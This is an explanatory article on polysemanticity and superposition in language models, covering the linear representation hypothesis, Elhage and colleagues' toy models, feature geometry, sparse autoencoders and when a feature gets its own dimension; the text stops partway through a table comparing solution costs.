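# Polysemanticity and superposition in language models: why some concepts get dedicated features and others are entangled

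## What polysemanticity and superposition mean

A unit in a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The best-known explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single unit responds to several. Both terms belong to interpretability research, which studies how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The simplest approach would be to label each unit, but polysemantic units make this difficult. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations between concepts.

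Some units do accept a label. InceptionV1 is an image classifier whose units researchers have studied one at a time, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe units in it that detect curves at a particular angle and one that detects dog heads in any pose. The same network has a unit, number 55 in the layer mixed4e, that responds to cats and to cars. *Feature Visualization* (2017) first reported it. The method there starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise the unit's activation, which is the number the unit outputs. When the researchers generated several images at once and added a term that pushed the images to differ, the same unit produced cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues later listed cat faces, cat legs and the shiny fronts of cars, and ruled out "some subtle shared feature" behind them. (One of those colleagues, Cammarata,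 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its classic vision examples.)

Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, also have such units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one unit in a very small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text.

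### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or change inside a model.

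A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a set of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the residual stream's size. In the simplest case, the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

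The hidden units of the MLP layer are its neurons. Each neuron affects the rest of the model by adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

Together, a layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a vector, a fixed set of proportions across the neurons. A single neuron's direction is the special case in which one proportion is 1 and the others are 0.

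Most work on superposition starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularized. It holds that the activation vector h of a layer, for an input x, is a weighted sum of directions:

h(x) = z₁(x)w₁ + z₂(x)w₂ + … + zₙ(x)wₙ

Here zᵢ(x) is the value of feature i, a number that is zero when the feature is absent, and wᵢ is the feature's direction. If feature 1 is "this text is French" and feature 2 is "this text is about law", then a French statute adds both w₁ and w₂ to the activations, and an English cookbook adds neither. The hypothesis requires only the sum to be linear, so recognizing that a text is about law may still take many nonlinear steps. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly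 the vector for "queen".

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the directions to words in a dictionary. The dictionary size is the total number of features, and the description length is the largest number of features needed to describe any one input. We would expect a language model to have a huge dictionary and short descriptions, because hardly any passage is about French law, DNA and fantasy games all at once.

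The formula doesn't settle whether the model, or a researcher, can recover the values from the activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear representation (the activations are such a sum) from linear accessibility (a fixed weighted sum of the activations recovers each value), and concludes that the first does not guarantee the second. Researchers also disagree about what "linear" requires. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), some take it to mean that every feature has a one-dimensional direction, and others only that features add and scale. Models arrange the months of the year in a circle, which some researchers count as evidence against one-dimensional directions. The paper shows that such circles can also emerge when a network compresses and rebuilds ordinary one-dimensional features.

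### Why the residual stream has no neurons

A single number in the residual stream, such as the 17th, has no clear meaning on its own. Suppose someone rotates every vector that the layers write into the residual stream and applies the opposite rotation wherever a layer reads from it. The rotations cancel, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the 17th number is now a blend of many old ones. The computation doesn't depend on which axes are used. Elhage and colleagues, who make this argument for word embeddings, say such a space has no privileged basis. Features can still have directions there, but knowing the axes doesn't help to find them.

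The hidden units of an MLP layer are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. If two units have the values 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become √2 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The rotation changes the result, so the model's computation depends on the axes of this space, which are called a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

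### An observation and a hypothesis about it

A researcher observes polysemanticity in a unit, such as a neuron, by collecting the inputs that make it fire and finding that they are unrelated. Deciding that they are unrelated takes some judgment. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the label is safe when the concepts arise independently in the data, which is seldom assured in real text.

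A layer is in superposition when the sum above has more features than the layer has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that this is why neurons are polysemantic. In a post titled *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan complained that colleagues and grantmakers often use the two terms interchangeably. If a layer with 512 neurons represents 5,000 features, some of its neurons must each help represent several features. But a polysemantic neuron does not show that its layer has more features than neurons. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

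Olah and colleagues gave superposition its name after studying a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars by their wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car signal spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They interpreted this as a way for the network to save neurons, with later layers still able to tell dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear together. A space with many dimensions has room for far more directions at nearly right angles than at exact right angles. Because the nearly perpendicular directions overlap, one feature can produce a false signal in the readout of another, which is called interference. Interference is rare when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and Elhage and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that training on sparse features produces superposition.

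The ideas are older than the name. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that Geoffrey Hinton's 1981 work already raised the possibility of neurons with several features, and compares this with what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Neuroscientists also speak of distributed codes, which Elhage and colleagues think covers two different things. Suppose a brain has to represent sixteen pictures, four shapes in four colors. It could use one neuron for each shape and one for each color, eight in all, or it could number the pictures in binary and use only four. Both codes are "distributed", but the first has a neuron for each of the eight features, while the binary code has fewer neurons than features, as in superposition. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a much shorter list of measurements,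 which is close to what a layer must do to read features in superposition. The earliest use of superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), where Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector of an ambiguous word is a superposition of vectors for its separate meanings.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

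Chan describes three ways a neuron can be polysemantic in a layer without superposition. In the simplest, the layer has no more features than neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. For example, in a layer with two neurons, "French" could have the direction (1, 1) and "computer code" the direction (1, −1), where a negative number means the neuron's activation falls below its resting level.

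| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code with English comments | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Code with French comments | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| English prose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose neuron 1's activation is the value of "French" plus the value of "code", and neuron 2's is "French" minus "code". Neuron 1 looks polysemantic on its own because it rises for both features. But half the sum of the two activations is exactly "French" and half the difference is exactly "code", so both features can be recovered without interference. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make both neurons monosemantic.

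Training can leave features at an angle to the neuron axes even though the nonlinearity favors the axes. Chan thinks the most likely reason is that training finds good solutions but seldom the best one. When features are sparse, there is little pressure to align them with the axes, because that pressure comes mostly from inputs on which both features are present. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarizes a similar result by Lecomte and colleagues, who proved that a network's random starting weights can leave a constant fraction of features sharing neurons even when neurons outnumber features. Correlated features may also end up in the same neuron.

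Sometimes the task itself calls for a mixture. The product of two numbers can take the form

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply, which settled on an approximation of this kind. Somebody who varied x and y one at a time would see a neuron respond to large values of either and might call it polysemantic. The problem has only two dimensions, so there is no superposition. One could also say that the observer had picked the wrong concepts, and that the sum and the difference were the natural features all along. Chan does not think that mixtures of this sort, or correlations, explain the blatant cases in language models, such as the neuron for citations and Korean.

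A neuron could also look polysemantic because the features are not directions. If the linear formula holds, doubling the activation vector doubles every feature and turns none of them into another. But *Polytope Lens* reports that scaling the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 could change the network's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". Chan takes this possibility seriously but expects that most behavior can be explained without nonlinear features, because linear methods work so well for reading and steering models.

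Chan's last possibility is that a network has no features in any useful sense. It might memorize its inputs in a dense binary code in which no single bit means anything. Theorists have designed networks like this by hand to prove results about capacity. These networks often need extremely large or small weights, and Chan doubts that training would ever produce them.

Bricken and colleagues found another route to polysemanticity when they tried to build language models without superposition. They forced activations to be so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time, which removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A model with one neuron, which either fires or stays silent, shows why. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among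 three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. A polysemantic neuron that fires for both A and B does better at next-token prediction, the task language models train on, because the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, reports that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each source. Chan guessed that superposition accounts for a substantial part, but admitted having no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. The survey adds that successful linear readouts and steering are evidence for linear representation but do not settle whether features are in superposition.

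### The sparse autoencoder

The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause. If the features just aren't aligned with the neurons, a rotation can separate them. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can separate them all, because rotation doesn't add axes. A researcher then needs a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions, and a way to identify the few that apply to each input.

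The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units out of a very large set. These units are its latents. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes the activation of each latent from the model's activation vector h:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

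The vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ are learned. The latent is active when h points far enough along eᵢ to clear a threshold that cᵢ sets. A decoder then adds up one learned vector dᵢ for each active latent, plus a constant vector b, to form an approximation ĥ:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to minimize a loss with two parts, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

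The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The number of latents is called the dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues used up to about 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

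Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that they correspond to real features of the model. The equation for ĥ has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, and researchers hope that fᵢ tracks the value of a real feature and that dᵢ points in its direction. They check whether the concept a latent appears to represent is present when the latent is active, and whether raising or lowering the latent's value changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept. A latent that passes both checks is good evidence that the model represents the concept. It is weaker evidence that the model's representation covers exactly the same cases as the latent, because researchers choose the dictionary size and λ, and other choices would give different latents.

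### The one-layer study of 2023

Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to compare latents with neurons in a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded so specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

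To find out how typical this was, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which, on how well a person could explain them. The rater saw samples ranging from weak to strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only the inputs that activate them most. On a scale with a maximum of 14, the median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a hypothesis. An automated test also favored latents, but by a smaller margin. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to judge which output tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

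The ratings are strong evidence that neurons in this model are hard to explain, but they come from one rater and a single-layer model. A neuron can also score 0 because the rater failed to recognize the one concept it represents. Low scores for neurons don't establish superposition either, since 500 features that don't line up with individual neurons would also produce them. The number of latents is better evidence for superposition. After excluding 460 that never or almost never fired, about 3,600 remained, roughly seven times the number of neurons. This may still overstate the number of features, because an SAE can split one feature among several latents.

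For any concept that a language model represents, we want to know whether it shares its neuron or direction with other concepts and, if so, which ones and why those in particular. We also want to know whether a researcher can work this out from only the activations and the latents fitted to them.

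## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can check directly how a layer stores them. Elhage and colleagues instead trained very small networks on artificial data for which they had defined every feature, how often it occurred and how much it mattered. They then looked at the direction each network used for each feature. Much of the theory of superposition builds on these toy models.

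### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. These numbers are the feature values that the previous section wrote as zᵢ. The network compresses them into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

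The matrix W has one column wᵢ for each feature, which is that feature's direction, so h is a sum of directions weighted by feature values, as in the linear representation hypothesis. The network reads feature i back by taking the dot product of h with the same vector wᵢ, adding a learned bias bᵢ and applying the ReLU. Using one vector for both writing and reading makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature, although a real model can use two different ones.

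Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over the inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

| In the toy model | In a language model |
|---|---|
| The list x | The values of all features on one token, as a much larger network with a neuron for every feature might hold them |
| The compressed list h | The activations of a layer with too few dimensions, such as the residual stream |
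| Wᵀ, b and the ReLU | The next layer, which reads features out of those activations |
| Sparsity S | How rarely a feature occurs (most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King) |
| Importance Iᵢ | How much an error in the feature harms the model's predictions |

The toy model only has to store values and return them, whereas a language model computes new features from old ones and predicts text. Like the residual stream, the list h has dimensions but no neurons, though a later section covers versions with hidden neurons. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use nearly the same toy model and defend the simplification. They argue that a model learns to represent many things in few dimensions mostly in its first and last matrices, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and that the layers in between mainly learn functions.

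Written out for a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference from the other active features. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other. With more than m features, the network must either leave some out by shrinking their columns to zero or let some directions overlap.

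### Why a linear network leaves features out

Without the ReLU, the network always does best by leaving features out. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that, for independent features, the loss behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first term is called feature benefit because it falls as the length of a feature's vector approaches one. The second term, interference, grows as feature vectors overlap more.

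The smallest case is two equally important features in one dimension. Their directions are then just two numbers, a and c, and the formula simplifies to

L ~ 1 + (1 − a² − c²)²

This loss can never be less than 1, which the network reaches by storing one feature perfectly (a = 1) and dropping the other (c = 0). Storing both at full length in opposite directions, with a = 1 and c = −1, gives a loss of 2. Some compromises, such as a = c = 0.71, also give a loss of 1, but then h holds only the sum of the two features and the network can't recover them separately. If one feature is even slightly more important than the other, the best solution is to store that feature alone.

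The same holds in larger networks. An m-dimensional layer passes on only m independent numbers, whatever its weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that a linear network with n independent, equally important features therefore loses at least as much as it would by dropping n − m of them. This is true even if the network reads and writes features with different vectors. The bound doesn't depend on sparsity, so making the features rarer doesn't help. In an experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, the linear network kept the five most important features.

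### What the ReLU changes

The earlier example had two features in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. Now we add a ReLU to the output. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8. The two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, so both outputs are correct. If only the second feature is present, h is negative, and the ReLU sets the first readout to 0 instead. The network makes an error only when both features are active. If they are equally strong, they cancel and h is zero, just as if both were absent.

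How often this happens depends on sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works out the case where each feature is on with probability p and otherwise off. If the network drops the second feature, it is wrong whenever that feature occurs, so its expected squared error is p. If it stores the two as an opposite pair, it is wrong about both whenever they occur together, so its expected squared error is 2p². The two choices are equally good at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.1 and 0.02, and at p = 0.01 they are 0.01 and 0.0002.

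In the same example, the best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A researcher who used a linear readout to look for one of these features would get a mediocre score, even though a layer with a ReLU could read it almost perfectly.

The argument extends to any number of dimensions. Suppose a network already stores m features at right angles, and we add one more by pointing it directly opposite an existing one. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, show that the gain is proportional to p, because the network now gets the new feature right whenever it occurs alone. The added error is proportional to p², because it arises only when both features occur at once. So if features are independent and rare enough, a network that gives each one its own dimension can always improve by letting some share.

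To see the general pattern, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features that are active at once:

L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀, the loss on empty inputs, only penalizes positive biases. For inputs with one active feature at full strength, the loss is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

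The same two terms appear as in the linear case, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. If two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it, so negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference by pushing it below zero.

From L₂ onward this protection is incomplete. The active features interfere with each other, and the ReLU can't correct the error in an active feature's value, because it only changes numbers below zero. Sparsity makes inputs with two or more active features rare. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and about 2% have two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs have two or more.

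A layer with hundreds of features will usually have several active at once, even if each is rare. If each of 400 features is active 5% of the time, an average of 20 are active at once. But features interfere only if their directions overlap. If the features form small groups at right angles to one another, interference depends on how many features in the same group are active. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks often had this structure.

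### Five features in two dimensions

An early experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" used five features of different importance and a hidden space with two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

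The pentagon's five feature directions have length one and are 72 degrees apart. Each feature therefore has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the two more distant features, which are 144 degrees away. When a single feature is active with the value 1, these cosines are the readouts for the other four. The table shows the outputs for a few inputs, with all biases at zero.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
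|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1, after the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2, after the ReLU | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, after the ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the squared interference before the ReLU is 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, which is more than the error of 1 from dropping the feature. The ReLU removes the two large negative values and leaves 0.19. On inputs with one active feature, a network that gave two of the five features their own dimensions and dropped the other three would have an average error of 0.6. Storing four features as two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth would give an average error of 0.2, so without a bias the pentagon is only slightly better.

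A negative bias improves it further. Suppose the network sets every bias to −0.45 and lengthens the vectors to a squared length of 1.45. A feature at full strength then gives 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbors get 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45, which is almost zero. But a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as only 0.28, and one below 0.31 disappears. The pentagon networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had a milder version of this, with slightly negative biases and vectors a little longer than one.

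In the last row of the table, features 1 and 3 are active and feature 2 is not, but feature 2 has the strongest output because its direction lies halfway between the other two. If features 1 and 3 were "French" and "law", and feature 2 were "cooking", a French statute would produce a stronger output for cooking than for French or law. This arrangement works only if such inputs are rare.

### How much of a dimension each feature has

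Elhage and colleagues measure the sharing with a quantity called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator counts how many features share its direction, with partial overlaps counting partially. For the pentagon,

D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 0.4

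so each feature has two fifths of a dimension, and the five together fill the two dimensions exactly. In an opposite pair the only overlap is −1, whose square is 1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and a feature that the network has dropped gets 0.

In any network, the features' dimensionalities add up to at most m, so one feature can have a larger share of a dimension only if others have less. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* arrives at the same quantity and calls it capacity.

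A feature's dimensionality, D, describes geometry and doesn't directly measure error. Its formula squares the overlaps between features, which removes their signs, so harmless negative interference counts as much as positive interference. Three features can form a triangle in two dimensions, with a cosine of −1/2 between every pair. Each has D = 2/3, yet the network recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

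To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden dimensions on 400 equally important features and varied how sparse the features were. For each network, they divided 30 by the approximate number of features it had stored. As sparsity increased, this ratio stayed near 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling smoothly, and in those networks the features had formed opposite pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features also clustered at a few other fractions.

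| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electric charges that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. The resemblance comes from L₁. If every stored feature has a vector of length one and the biases are zero, the feature benefit is constant and only the interference is left to minimize. Training then has to spread the vectors over a sphere as if they were charges, except that vectors more than 90 degrees apart don't repel each other.

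Triangles and pentagons appear in a space with 30 dimensions because the features split into small groups at right angles to each other. Take the triangular bipyramid, which is the Thomson solution for five points in three dimensions. Three of its features form a triangle and get 2/3 of a dimension each, while the other two form an opposite pair and get 1/2 each, rather than all five getting an equal 3/5. The pair is at right angles to the triangle, so the two groups don't interfere with each other.

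Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, tested this on a larger scale with 3,200 training runs, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. In nearly all of them, the dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the number of hidden dimensions. They proved that if the two are exactly equal, the features must divide into groups at right angles to each other, with the directions inside each group spread evenly over the group's dimensions. All the shapes in the table satisfy this condition, but so do many less regular arrangements, because an even spread doesn't determine the shape for most group sizes. Very sparse features fit this pattern less closely, and some of them overlapped with several groups.

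### Why large spaces have room for so many directions

Directions arranged in a pentagon overlap a lot, and a network can use them only because features are rarely active and the ReLU removes most of the interference. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even randomly chosen directions hardly overlap.

To see why, take two random vectors of length one in m dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√m in size. That is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.18 in 30, and 0.016 in 4,096, a common width for a language model. An angle with a cosine of 0.016 is within one degree of a right angle.

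The number of available directions grows very quickly with the overlap we allow. In 4,096 dimensions, a standard bound on random vectors guarantees about 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines all lie between -0.1 and 0.1. With a limit of 0.2, it guarantees more than 10¹⁷. For any fixed limit above zero, the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Random directions are also close to the best possible. When there are many more features than the layer's m dimensions, no arrangement can bring the mean squared overlap much below 1/m, the value for random directions. Liu and colleagues use a related limit, the Welch bound, under which the largest overlap among n directions of length one is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). As n grows, this minimum approaches 1/√m, which is the root-mean-square overlap of random directions.

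Even small overlaps between pairs of features can still make a feature hard to read, because the interference from all active features adds up. Suppose 300 features are active at full strength in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. If their overlaps with another feature have random signs, they partly cancel, and the total interference is typically about √(300/4096), or 0.27 times that feature's signal at full strength. If the overlaps all had the same sign, the total would be 4.7 times the signal.

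Estimates of a layer's capacity depend on how features are read out and which combinations of features the readout must handle. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear readout that works for every possible combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as k². An algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the total number of features. The next layer of a transformer can't run such a search in one step, but it only has to handle the combinations that occur in text.

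Guo and colleagues studied the toy model at a size where these statistics matter more than individual shapes. They used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at once in one set of runs. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were all identical. One group had vectors of about full length, and the other had vectors of almost zero length. The networks always stored more features than they had dimensions. Widening the network shrank the second group until every feature had a direction. A theory that leaves out the exact shapes and assumes only that the stored features' mean squared overlap is as small as possible predicted both the loss and the number of stored features well.

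The same theory estimates how wide a network must be to store everything. With an average of E active features, the error from dropping a feature is proportional to E/n and doesn't depend on the width. The error from storing it along with all the others is roughly proportional to (E²/nm) log(n/E), which falls as the network gets wider. The two are similar when

m ≈ E log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265. Doubling the total to 20,000 raises it only to about 300, while doubling the number active at once raises it to about 460. In this model, a layer's width limits how many features it can handle at the same time much more than how many it can know about.

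### Whether the shapes carry over to real models

Elhage and colleagues doubted from the start that language models arrange features in neat triangles and pentagons. They called this geometry in some ways "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance it was at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but considered the geometry "much more uncertain".

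Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI soon reproduced the results on equally important features, so the shapes are not an accident of the original code. But they used the same toy model, and changing the model changes the shapes. With a quadratic function in place of the ReLU, features tend to share one large block of dimensions instead of forming small groups. The shapes also depend on the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained ReLU networks on correlated features and found that narrow networks arranged the features in a circle, while wider ones used opposite pairs. Real features differ in frequency and importance and often occur together, so there is little reason to expect the regular shapes that come from identical, independent features.

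The statistical picture has some support from real models. Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices of four families of open language models. Each matrix has one vector per vocabulary token, often more than 50,000 vectors in a few thousand dimensions, so many of them have to overlap. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m with model width m, as the toy model predicts. Random vectors would show the same trend, however, so the measurement can't establish whether training determined which tokens overlap. It also treats each token as a feature, and provides little evidence about how intermediate layers store concepts such as "this text is French".

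## When a feature gets a dimension of its own

Most of the toy networks so far had identical features, so the only question was how many would fit. Real features differ in how much they matter and how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature: the network does not represent it, stores it in a dimension shared with other features, or gives it its own dimension. A toy network with two features and one dimension can produce all three outcomes.

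### The boundary for two features

Suppose two independent features are each active with probability p and, when active, take a random value between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance r ≤ 1. The network can store the first and ignore the second, or it can store both in opposite directions.

If it ignores the second feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average value, p/2, which it can set with the bias. The expected squared error is then the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Weighted by importance, this gives

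cost of ignoring = r(p/3 − p²/4)

Now suppose the network stores the features as an opposite pair, with vectors of length one and zero biases. It makes an error only when both are active, which has probability p². If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, for example, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both outputs are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6 on average, so

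cost of sharing = (1 + r)p²/6

Sharing is better when

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

| Importance of the second feature (r) | Sharing is better when p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

When r is small, the threshold is close to 2r, so sparse features share a dimension even if their importance is very unequal. If both features are active 1% of the time, the first gets the dimension to itself only if it is about 200 times as important as the second.

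The formula compares two solutions that we chose in advance, and training might find others. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks on this problem, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency of both features from 100% down to 1%. They trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram had the three regions that a calculation like the one above predicts. At p = 0.3, for instance, our formula predicts that the network should ignore the second feature if its importance is below 0.24, share the dimension between the two features up to about 4.2, and give it to the second feature alone beyond that. Above p = 0.57 there is no shared region, and the second feature goes directly from being ignored to having the dimension to itself when its importance passes 1.

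The changes are abrupt. At a boundary, two quite different sets of weights have the same loss, and the best solution jumps from one to the other.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without a bias and found another outcome. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, when both features are important and usually active, the best weights in that version are both about 0.71, as in one of the linear network's compromises. Each output is then the average of the two features. McGrath called these features "confused". With a bias and two equally important features, this solution has exactly the same loss as dropping one of them.

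### Making room by pairing the others

With two features and one dimension, a network can give one feature its own dimension only by dropping the other. With three features and two dimensions, it can instead have the other two share the remaining dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared four solutions. The losses below use the same assumptions as before, with importance r for the third feature and 1 for the other two.

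| Solution | Cost |
|---|---|
| Drop the third feature | r(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop one of the others | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the third feature with one of the others | (1 + r)p²/6 |
| Pair the other two and give the third its own dimension | p²/3 |

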